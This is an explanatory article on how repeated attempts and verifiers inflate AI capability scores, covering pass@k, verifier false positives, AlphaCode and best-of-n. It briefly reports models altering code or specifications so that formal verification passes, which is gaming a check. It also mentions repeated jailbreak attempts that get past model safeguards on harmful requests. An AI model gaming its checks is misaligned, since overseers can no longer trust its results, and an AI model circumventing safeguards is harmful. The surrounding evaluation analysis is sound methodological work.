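# Telling Generation Ability from Selection in AI Capability Evaluations

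## What a capability score is made of

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, marks the results, and usually reports a single score, the share of tasks solved. Developers use these scores to compare models, and buyers use them to choose products. Some companies and laws also set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must adopt stronger safeguards. Test scores are a large part of the evidence on whether a model has reached one.

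Two systems can get the same score in different ways. Suppose each solves 80 of 100 programming problems. The first uses a model that writes a correct program on four tries out of five. The second uses a model that succeeds on perhaps one try in fifty, but its software generates several hundred programs per problem with the model, runs them all against a set of tests, and submits one that passes.

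Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured a milder pair of this kind. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of openly available programming models, on MBPP+, a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, made up of 378 short Python problems. Coder-32B, with 32 billion parameters, solved 77.9% of them with one attempt each. Coder-7B, less than a quarter the size, solved 77.8% when it wrote eight programs per problem and a simple routine picked one. The routine ran the tests that come with the benchmark and, among the programs that passed, chose the one the model had given the highest average probability. Separate hidden tests then determined whether the chosen program was correct. Coder-7B does fairly well on these problems even without selection, since a compressed version of it solved 71.6% in a single attempt.

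Whether a model fails at generation or selection determines what its developer should fix. When Galanti and colleagues allowed 500 attempts per task, 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, still had no correct program among the candidates, so no filter could have selected one. On another benchmark, BigCodeBench, correct programs were often among the candidates, but the model's own tests gave identical results for right and wrong programs. Better tests would help there, and a bigger model might be a waste of money.

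A buyer may not get the filter with the product. The compressed Coder-7B scored 67.9% on BigCodeBench with 50 attempts and the benchmark's own tests, but 53.5% with tests it wrote itself. A company whose programming jobs come without tests is buying performance closer to the lower figure.

A regulator has to consider people who can test a model's outputs and pick out the ones that work. Suppose a model writes a working attack on some piece of software once in two hundred tries. That is of little use to someone who gets one try and cannot check the result, but much more useful to someone with a spare computer on which to run all two hundred. The single-attempt score does not reflect this advantage.

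### Why one model gives many answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then samples, or draws, one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One different draw in the opening line of a program can lead to a different algorithm twenty lines later, so the same question produces different answers, some right and some wrong.

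A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time, but on commercial services the answer often varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation mainly to server load. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which individual users can't see or control.

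Experiments with repeated attempts need this variation, since a model that always wrote the same program would gain nothing from a second try. Galanti and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 partly for this reason. The variation also means that a model usually solves a given problem some fraction of the time, rather than always or never.

### Terms

The examples for the three rates at the bottom of this table all come from one model on one benchmark. Galanti and colleagues ran Bonsai 50 times on every task in BigCodeBench. Bonsai is a ready-made version of Qwen3.6-27B with each parameter reduced to one bit.

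| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The model, or model with its tools, that produces candidate answers | Coder-7B writing eight programs |
| Selector | Whatever decides which candidate to keep | An editor choosing one of five AI-written headlines |
| Verifier | A selector that judges whether a candidate is correct, perfectly or with errors | A set of tests that a program must pass |
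| Scaffold | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions | A program that lets the model open files and run commands |
| Elicitation | The effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance | Rewriting the instructions until the model stops misreading them |
| Inference compute | The computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens | Eight programs of 500 tokens each use 4,000 tokens |
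| Single-attempt success rate (pass@1) | The chance that one attempt, taken without choosing among several, is correct | 19.2% |
| Coverage (pass@k) | The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which | 72.3% with 50 attempts |
| Returned-answer accuracy | The chance that the one answer the whole system hands over is correct | 63.4% after tests pick from the 50 |

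So an honest report could give this model's score as 19%, 63% or 72%. The gap between its single-attempt rate of 19.2% and its coverage of 72.3% comes from tasks that the model can solve but usually doesn't. The score drops from 72.3% to 63.4% because, on about nine tasks in a hundred, the selector chose a wrong program when a correct one was among the 50. The uncompressed version of the same model had a single-attempt rate of 26.7% and a coverage of 70.8%. Compression had therefore reduced the model's reliability (how often it solves a task) but left its reach (which tasks it can solve at all) about the same, which no single score would have shown.

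Which rate matters depends on who is asking. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) considers a team running a question-answering service. Its users receive one answer per question, so a correct answer among a hundred candidates helps them only if the system selects it. The team needs returned-answer accuracy, but many published studies report coverage.

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. They reject some correct candidates and accept some wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by the share of correct candidates it accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts, and calculations for repeated attempts depend on both rates.

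### AlphaCode, an early case

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, in which competitors read a problem and write a program that must pass hidden tests. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of how researchers test AI agents, summarizes AlphaCode's results as a rise in accuracy from near 0% without retries to more than 15% with a thousand retries and more than 30% with a million. These figures are too old to show what current models can do, but they are still worth examining because the AlphaCode paper separates the model's contribution from the filter's unusually well.

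*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The model wrote up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++, with randomised hints about the problem's type and difficulty to keep the programs varied. The system ran them all on the few example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which were more than 99% of the total but could still leave thousands. A second model then generated extra test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

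The largest AlphaCode model, without the grouping step, solved 16.9% of the validation problems when it generated a thousand programs per problem, 23.9% with ten thousand, 28.2% with a hundred thousand and 31.8% with a million. Grouping raised the last figure to 34.2%. Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed the hidden tests, so all five scores reflect ten attempts per problem rather than one.

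Li and colleagues also tried removing the filter and submitting ten programs at random. The solve rate then stayed flat however many programs the model wrote, so the whole rise from a thousand programs to a million depended on selection. The model mattered too, because a filter can select a correct program only if the model has written one. In another experiment, they kept the filter and changed the model. A smaller version that had first learned from public code solved 21.5% of problems from a hundred thousand programs, and a version that had skipped that stage solved 10.5%. They also report a large gap between their best selection method and a perfect one.

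### Where selection enters

AlphaCode's main filter was a visible step between the model's programs and the ten submissions. Selection can also affect a score at other points, some of which are easy to overlook.

- The choice of tasks. Galanti and colleagues removed 106 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks for their main experiments, because the official solutions failed on their own setup. That is ordinary housekeeping. An evaluator who removed tasks because the model failed them would also end up with a tidy percentage, and a much less meaningful one.
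- The input shown to the model. On a selection of problems, 3.0% of the programs from a small AlphaCode model were correct when it worked from the original wording. With a simplified description the share was 15.7%. Whoever writes the simplified version has already worked out which parts of the problem matter, and that was part of the job.
- Checks during a run. An agent may run a test, see an error message and try again, which is fair enough if the same test exists in ordinary use. Sometimes, though, the retry happens only because the evaluator has the answer key and knows the first answer was wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling such results "oracle-assisted", since a working system would have to pay for some other way of deciding when to retry.
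- The choice among finished runs. AlphaCode's filter belongs here, and so does the routine that picked from Coder-7B's eight programs. The selector need not check anything. Majority voting, which returns whatever answer most runs agree on, also raises scores on several mathematics and knowledge benchmarks.
- The scoring rule. If an evaluator counts a question as solved when any of a hundred answers is right, the rule itself is acting as a perfect selector, one that no user will have. Marking can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues found that in earlier programming datasets, 30% or more of the programs that passed every test were in fact wrong.
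- Training. AlphaCode learned from both correct and incorrect contest entries, each with a label. When it came to the test, its instructions always included the label for a correct entry. This sort of selection ends up inside the model, and a user gets the benefit without having to filter anything.
- The choice of what to publish. Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten recent contests and reported all ten. On average it ranked in the top 54.3% of entrants. In its best contest it ranked in the top 20.9%, and in its worst in the top 73.9%. A press release about the best contest alone would have been accurate in every word.

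The points overlap in practice. An agent might write a program, test it, throw it away and write another. If the evaluator counts all of this as one attempt, the discarding is part of the generator; otherwise it is a selector. A single-attempt rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says what counts as one attempt.

### Ability of what

Getting from a model's test score to a claim like "this model can program" takes an argument, because the claim is about what the model will do outside the test. Jo and Wilson (2026) make this point in *Position* with tools from psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities. They argue that benchmark results look like measurements but are inferences, and that every such inference rests on some theory of what it is to be capable.

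Most AI evaluations implicitly use the simplest available theory, which treats a score as true ability plus random error and averages over many questions so that the errors cancel. Item response theory instead treats ability as a hidden quantity and accounts for each question's difficulty. Jo and Wilson applied both theories, along with two based on separate skills, to seven open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but under item response theory its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

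The assumption that errors cancel out fits AI systems badly. Jo and Wilson list wording, sampling settings and test-time strategy as factors that systematically raise or lower scores. For example, letting a system keep the best of eight answers raises its score if the selector is competent, and averaging over more questions won't remove the effect. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which conditions they held fixed. In their own experiments, Jo and Wilson fixed the test-time strategy and allowed no selection among several answers.

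They also consider the objection that many benchmarks are just engineering tools for quick comparisons and need no theory. They reply that using a benchmark this way still commits people to assumptions about which differences matter. The objection has some merit inside a laboratory, where a team comparing this week's model with last week's, using the same filter and the same number of attempts, can get by without a theory of capability. It no longer holds once the score appears in an announcement or a safety report, because readers don't know what the filter was.

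A reader needs at least to know whose ability the score describes. It may be that of the model alone, the model with a selector, or a team that includes people. Coder-7B's score of 77.8% on MBPP+ is good evidence of what the model can do with eight attempts and the benchmark's tests, but it would be wrong to attribute that score to the model alone.

One can reasonably argue that the selector is part of the ability. Human contestants also run the example tests and fix their programs before submitting them, and they still get credit for the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that taking the best of several attempts can be seen as another elicitation strategy, a way of getting good work out of an agent. The argument holds as long as the selector is available wherever the model is used. AlphaCode's filter would have worked in any contest because every contest problem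 comes with example tests, but a selector that relies on an answer key works only in the evaluation, because only the evaluator has the key.

Teams of people and AI are the hardest case because people select in many ways at once. A mathematician working with a model may pick a promising problem, reword it, stop a failing run and read thirty drafts before finding one worth keeping. METR suggests that the same measures of score against spending can apply to a person and an agent working together, and says the spending should ideally include every cost. It cites GDPval, a test built on economically valuable work, whose speed and cost measures include the expert's time reviewing and redoing the output as well as the cost of generating it. If an evaluation leaves out the expert's hours, the mathematician's work of reading thirty drafts goes uncounted, and the result looks like one correct proof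 by an AI.

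## The arithmetic of making many attempts and keeping one

Suppose a model solves a task on a fraction p of its attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one of them is correct, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Small success rates grow quickly under this formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, and gave its single-attempt success rate on three Python problems. The rate was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for a function that unscrambles text. By the formula, ten attempts give coverage of almost 100%, 84% and 5%, and a hundred attempts raise the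 third figure to 39%. As a rule of thumb, a model that succeeds on average once in N tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success in N tries.

The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw, independent of the others. If an agent reads its failed program before trying again, its attempts are not independent, and it may do better or worse than the formula predicts.

### Estimating coverage from a batch of attempts

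An evaluator doesn't know p and has only n attempts, of which c were correct. The simplest way to measure coverage at k attempts is to make exactly k and check whether any passes. This gives only a yes or no for each task, so the result varies a lot from one run to the next.

Chen and colleagues made more attempts than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. They then worked out what share of all the possible groups of k attempts from that batch would contain no correct one. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, their estimate for a task is

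pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

If two of five attempts are correct, the estimated pass@2 is 70%. Five attempts make ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain only failed attempts. The other seven each contain at least one correct answer.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into the coverage formula gives too low a value on average. Here, a rate of 2/5 gives 1 − 0.6² = 64%. This calculation is equivalent to drawing the pair with replacement, so one failed attempt can count twice. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a team that makes more attempts would report a better score for the same model, but some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The estimator that Chen and colleagues propose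 is unbiased, so it gives the right value on average for any batch size.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator needs at least k attempts on every task, so measuring coverage at 10,000 takes 10,000 attempts per task unless the evaluator forecasts it from fewer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the mistake of using n for the number of test cases that a single program has to pass. A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts only as one failed attempt in the formula.

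The choice of k, the number of attempts, also matters when comparing models, because a change to a model can raise its single-attempt success rate while lowering its coverage at larger k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore uses 256 attempts per problem and reports coverage at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### From a correct candidate to a correct answer

Returned-answer accuracy is coverage multiplied by a second factor:

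chance of success = chance that a correct candidate exists × chance that the system selects it, if it exists

When an improved version of Codex generated 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the program to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token, 44.5% were correct. This selection method therefore picked a correct program for about 57% of the problems that had one.

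*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent case. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% in a single run. At least one of eight runs produced a correct fix for 79.0% of the issues, and a selector built from models that criticise and compare the candidates returned a correct one for 76.4%. The second factor, 76.4 divided by 79.0, is about 97%. This overstates the selector's skill, because picking one of the eight at random would have given about 85%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prefer to report how much of the gap between 67.0% and 79.0% the selector closed, which was 78.3%.

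Srinivasan Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives an exact formula for the product of the two factors in a common arrangement, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts nothing, the system submits nothing and fails. The formula uses four quantities:

- τ is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts.
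- f is the false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.
- a = τp is the chance that one attempt is correct and accepted.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt is accepted at all, rightly or wrongly.

The proof turns on a reordering. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling all N candidates, going through them in order and submitting the first one the verifier accepts. For the system to succeed at position i, the verifier must reject the first i − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)^(i − 1), and the next one must be correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding this up over all N positions gives a geometric series:

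S = a + a(1 − s) + a(1 − s)² + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The bracket on the right is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and a/s is the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and S rises towards its limit, a/s, which is the precision ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already argued that false positives cap the accuracy of repeated attempts, however much compute a developer uses. Iyengar's formula gives both this cap and the score after any number of attempts.

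The ceiling is easier to see as odds. Among accepted candidates, the odds of correct to wrong are

(τ/f) × p/(1 − p)

The first part comes from the verifier and the second from the generator. If a model solves a task once in a million attempts, a verifier that accepts one in a thousand wrong answers is nearly useless, because it accepts about a thousand wrong answers for each right one. With τ = 0.9, the ceiling is then 0.09%. The next section covers how low f gets in practice.

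### Two generators and two verifiers

Suppose that generator A is correct on 2% of its attempts and generator B on 20%, and that each makes 100 attempts at a task. Two verifiers each accept 90% of correct attempts, but the weak one accepts 5% of wrong attempts and the strong one accepts 0.1%.

On average, about 2 of A's 100 attempts are correct and 98 are wrong. The weak verifier accepts an average of 1.8 correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so 1.8 in 6.7 accepted answers, or 27%, are correct. The strong verifier also accepts 1.8 correct answers but only about 0.1 wrong ones, which raises the ceiling to 95%. For B, the weak verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, so the ceiling is 82%.

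| Attempts | A, weak verifier | A, strong verifier | B, weak verifier | B, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| No limit | 26.9% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 99.6% |

With 100 attempts, A with the strong verifier scores 81% and B with the weak one scores 82%. An ordinary benchmark would not distinguish the two systems, although their generators differ tenfold. A finds at least one correct answer 87% of the time, and the strong verifier then submits a correct one in 93% of those cases. B practically always finds a correct answer, but the weak verifier fails to submit one in almost a fifth of cases.

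The two systems' scores differ in other rows of the table. With ten attempts, the first system scores 16.5% and the second 75%. With a thousand, the first would score about 95%, while the second would stay at 82% because the second reaches its maximum with far fewer attempts.

The verifier makes very little difference to A at ten attempts, where the two columns differ by three points, but an enormous difference at a hundred. With few attempts, the usual problem is that none is correct. Wrong answers that slip through become the main problem only once correct ones are regularly present. An evaluator who tests a verifier on a small number of attempts could therefore conclude that its quality hardly matters, which would be badly wrong for the full run.

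The verifier's two kinds of mistake affect the score differently. Suppose the strong verifier accepts only 45% of correct answers instead of 90%. A's score at 100 attempts falls from 81% to 57%, but it recovers to 78% at 200 attempts. Rejecting correct answers mostly wastes attempts, which a developer can offset by running more attempts. More attempts do not offset the effect of accepting wrong answers, and with the weak verifier A's score would not rise above 27% even after a million attempts.

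All of this assumes that the system picks at random among the accepted candidates and that the candidates are independent. A hundred copies of one program, for example, amount to one attempt. Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't account for duplicates and near-duplicates, which may make it least accurate when N is large.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

In the example, every task had the same p. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so putting the average success rate into the coverage formula gives an answer that is wrong, sometimes by a lot.

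The three Codex problems are an example of this. Their average success rate is 36%. If each problem had that rate, ten attempts would give 99% coverage. Their actual coverage after ten attempts is 100%, 84% and 5%, which averages 63%.

Iyengar reports almost the same gap on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give coverage of 96%. The success rates measured for each problem give coverage of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

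Any error from using the average p makes failure look rarer than it is. Extra attempts do nothing for tasks the model would have solved anyway and very little for those it hardly ever solves. Because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, its average over the tasks is at least as large as its value at the average p.

The effect can be much larger than on MATH. A third generator might succeed 20% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. Its average rate would be 2%, the same as A's, so single-attempt scores would not distinguish the two. With 100 attempts and the strong verifier, A scores 81% and this generator scores 10%, which more attempts would not raise.

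Averaging a verifier's mistakes across tasks can also mislead, in this case by making the expected score too low. The weak verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every wrong answer on one task in twenty, perhaps because that task's tests are broken, and none on the rest. Generator A then scores about 80% with 100 attempts, compared with 27% when the 5% rate applies evenly to every task. The broken task is lost either way, but the verifier now rejects every wrong answer on the other nineteen.

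Iyengar's convergence results show that if every task has at least some minimum false positive rate, the score approaches its ceiling exponentially fast and further attempts soon add little. If many tasks have false positive rates close to zero, the score may keep rising slowly for much longer. Predicting a system's score therefore requires the success and false positive rates for individual tasks, or at least their distributions, rather than just the benchmark-wide rates.

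### The power law and where it comes from

The spread of difficulty also explains a regularity researchers found when they began making thousands of attempts per task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested small and medium-sized open models on mathematics and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Coverage sometimes rose enormously. Pythia-160M, tiny even by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

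In many cases the curves followed a simple law. Written with N for the number of attempts, and with α and β as constants fitted for each model and benchmark, it is

−log(coverage) ≈ α × N^(−β)

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks the model has not solved. Under the law, each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by about the same number, which is 2 if β is 0.3. A model that leaves 20% of the tasks unsolved after 100 attempts would leave roughly 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000.

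Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is less exact than in the well-known laws relating a model's performance to its training compute. It was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs. The Pythia models solved no problems in CodeContests, a set of competition programming tasks, in 10,000 attempts each, so a law about how coverage grows doesn't help there.

The law is also odd. By the formula at the start of this section, the chance of failing any single task is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster than a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on Brown and colleagues' data for 128 MATH problems and on data for 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards of several leading models. In both sets, each problem or request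 followed the exponential curve, but in most cases the average over all of them followed a power law.

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark have success rates p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all N attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^N over that range, which is 1/(N + 1). After 9 attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, after 99 attempts 1%, and after 999 attempts 0.1%. The unsolved share follows a power law with β = 1, even though each task's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

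Within N attempts, the model usually solves any task whose success rate is well above 1/N. The tasks still unsolved are mostly those with rates around 1/N or lower, so the average curve depends on how many such tasks there are. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large N, the power law holds with exponent β if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(β − 1) as p approaches zero. A small β means there are many tasks that the model can solve, but only very rarely.

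Their explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose safeguards failed under repeated attacks faster than any power law would predict. Attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

A coverage curve therefore depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. If a benchmark's makers add fifty tasks that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the model's curve bends and the fitted exponent β changes, even though the model has not changed. This is a good reason not to treat β as a property of the model or carry it over from one benchmark to another. It also makes forecasts risky, because the tasks that determine coverage at 10,000 attempts usually go unsolved in a run of 100.

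### When coverage rewards guessing

A program that answers four-option questions at random has a success rate of 25%. With 16 attempts at each question, its coverage is 1 − 0.75^16, or 99%, even though every answer is still a guess.

Suppose a second model always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, so its coverage is 50% at any number of attempts. The random guesser has higher coverage at 16 attempts, 99% to 50%, but a lower single-attempt success rate, 25% to 50%. A user would want the second model. In terms of the two factors, the guesser almost always has a correct answer among its 16, but nothing about the answers shows which one it is, so picking one brings the score back to 25%.

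Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct tasks in which nearly every candidate is good, yet a selector with no outside information can't tell good from bad better than chance. More attempts don't help, because the candidates look the same regardless of which ones are bad. To do better, the selector needs outside information, such as the result of running the program or checking a proof.

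*Beyond Pass@k* (2025), which shares only its main title with the 2026 paper on test cases, traces the problem to the way coverage weights tasks. It proposes plotting a curve that shows, for each reliability level from 0 to 100%, the share of tasks that the model solves at least that often. The unweighted area under the curve is the single-attempt success rate. Coverage at k attempts is a weighted average of the same curve, and the weights shift towards the lowest levels as k grows. At k = 100, about 63% of the weight falls on reliability levels below 1%. As k increases without limit, coverage approaches the share of tasks on which the model has a nonzero chance of success, however small. On the four-option questions, the guesser would score zero at every reliability level above 25%.

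Random guessing raises coverage more when there are fewer possible answers. If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing at k = 1,000 finds the right one 63% of the time. Working programs of more than trivial length are such a tiny fraction of all possible texts that random guessing will effectively never produce one, so coverage on programming tasks is better evidence of the model's ability. Weak tests make this evidence less reliable, because a program can pass them by giving correct outputs for only a few inputs.

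Brown and colleagues checked for lucky answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. They read 105 worked solutions that ended in the correct number, and more than 90% contained valid reasoning. For the problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, they read 15 solutions. Eleven were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the coverage on that benchmark came from valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are more likely on multiple-choice tests, so a coverage figure from one should always be reported with the score that random guessing would get.

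### How far selection moves the output

Instead of using a pass-or-fail verifier, many systems score every candidate and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. The system's outputs then follow a different probability distribution from the generator's, and researchers often measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over the system's outputs, where p is an output's probability under the whole system and q is its probability under the generator alone. The divergence is zero if selection doesn't change the distribution.

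For best-of-n the usual formula is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible output can be given a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws then has density n × u^(n − 1), and the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 100 this is 3.6 with natural logarithms, or about 5.2 bits. Roughly speaking, the answers returned by a system that keeps the best of 100 draws are typically 37 times as likely to come from that system as from one draw of the generator.

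Papers had often stated this formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a selector prefers 1. However large n becomes, the system can at most output 1 every time, which is a change of one bit, but the formula grows without limit.

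The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n attempts. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ in natural-log units. For n = 100 and no output with a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.02. Long essays and programs usually meet this condition easily, but multiple-choice and short numerical answers don't.

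This number is only a partial measure of how much of a result came from selection. It limits how far the filter can have moved the output away from what the generator would normally write. But the formula contains only n, so the divergence measures the amount of selection and not whether the selector is choosing anything worth having. A selector that returns the longest of a hundred essays moves the distribution by the same 5.2 bits as one that returns the best argued, or the first in alphabetical order.

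The divergence can even grow while the answers get worse. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct and receive a good score, 79% are wrong and receive a poor one, and 1% are wrong but receive the highest score. The best-scoring of ten answers is correct 81% of the time. With a hundred attempts, at least one of the high-scoring wrong answers usually appears and is selected, so the system is correct only 37% of the time. With a thousand, it is almost never correct. The divergence rises from 1.7 bits at ten attempts to 4.1 bits at a hundred.

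Extra attempts can lower the expected score on a task when the highest-scoring answer is kept, but never when the answer is picked at random from those accepted. As n grows, the best-of-n result depends on the answers at the very top of the scorer's range, which may be better or worse than the rest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyses the same danger in terms of a proxy score and a true one, and attributes the decline in true quality to the proxy's overestimates. An evaluator who sees a best-of-n score rise with n should therefore check whether it is the selector's own score, which is guaranteed to rise even if the answers are no more often correct.

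## How well real verifiers pick the right answer

The formula in the last section uses the rates at which a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. Both rates depend on what information the verifier uses. Many of the measurements below come from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, for which Iyengar collected published answers and verdicts on seven benchmarks. Most of the models that wrote those answers are now old, so the figures are better evidence of how verifiers fail than of how often they fail today.

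### Proof checkers and crash detectors

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan classify proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers with no false positives. A proof checker can only make the less harmful mistake of failing to accept a correct proof, for example because time runs out.

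A proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone has mistranslated the problem, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Software verification has the same limit. VeriFast, which checks C programs, can establish that a program never violates its specification, but somebody has to write the specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) had language models write them. It counted how many functions passed and how often a model had changed the code or the conditions the code was supposed to meet. A function that passes after such a change has passed a different check from the intended one.

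A crash detector runs a program on an input and reports whether it crashes. A crash is hard to fake, but it may come from a different flaw than the one the task was about. CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, therefore runs each input on both a vulnerable and a patched version of the program. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an input counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the patched one. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patched version, so the second check is possible only in the benchmark.

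### Unit tests

Unit tests check a program's results only on chosen inputs, so they can miss errors on other inputs. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or were far too slow on large inputs.

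Sun and colleagues found a more recent case in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The task was to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector faster than a standard library does. One program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails when the entries differ enormously in magnitude. It still got full marks, because the benchmark's two correctness tests use the same random seed and so check the same ordinary matrix of each size. The speed test uses a hundred more matrices per size but never checks the answers. Sun and colleagues' verifier, which can write and run checks, tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program fails.

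Such gaps tend to be concentrated in a few tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against the public tests in CodeContests. On most tasks the tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many.

A wrong program that passes the tests may also do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues accounted for this by giving one point for a correct program and subtracting points for an accepted wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the score included no penalty for making more attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries. After that, most of the programs the tests accepted were for hard tasks, and these were more often wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

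### Why better models get more errors past the same tests

In their main experiment, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they could not have seen this if they had used the same tests to select programs and to mark them.

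Iyengar reanalyzed their data to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the original tests. More capable models had higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and false positive rate across 17 models. On HumanEval+, the rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

This is probably because models of different ability make different mistakes. A weak model's wrong program usually fails on ordinary inputs, so almost any test catches it. A strong model gets ordinary inputs right, and its mistakes are on unusual inputs that a short set of tests leaves out.

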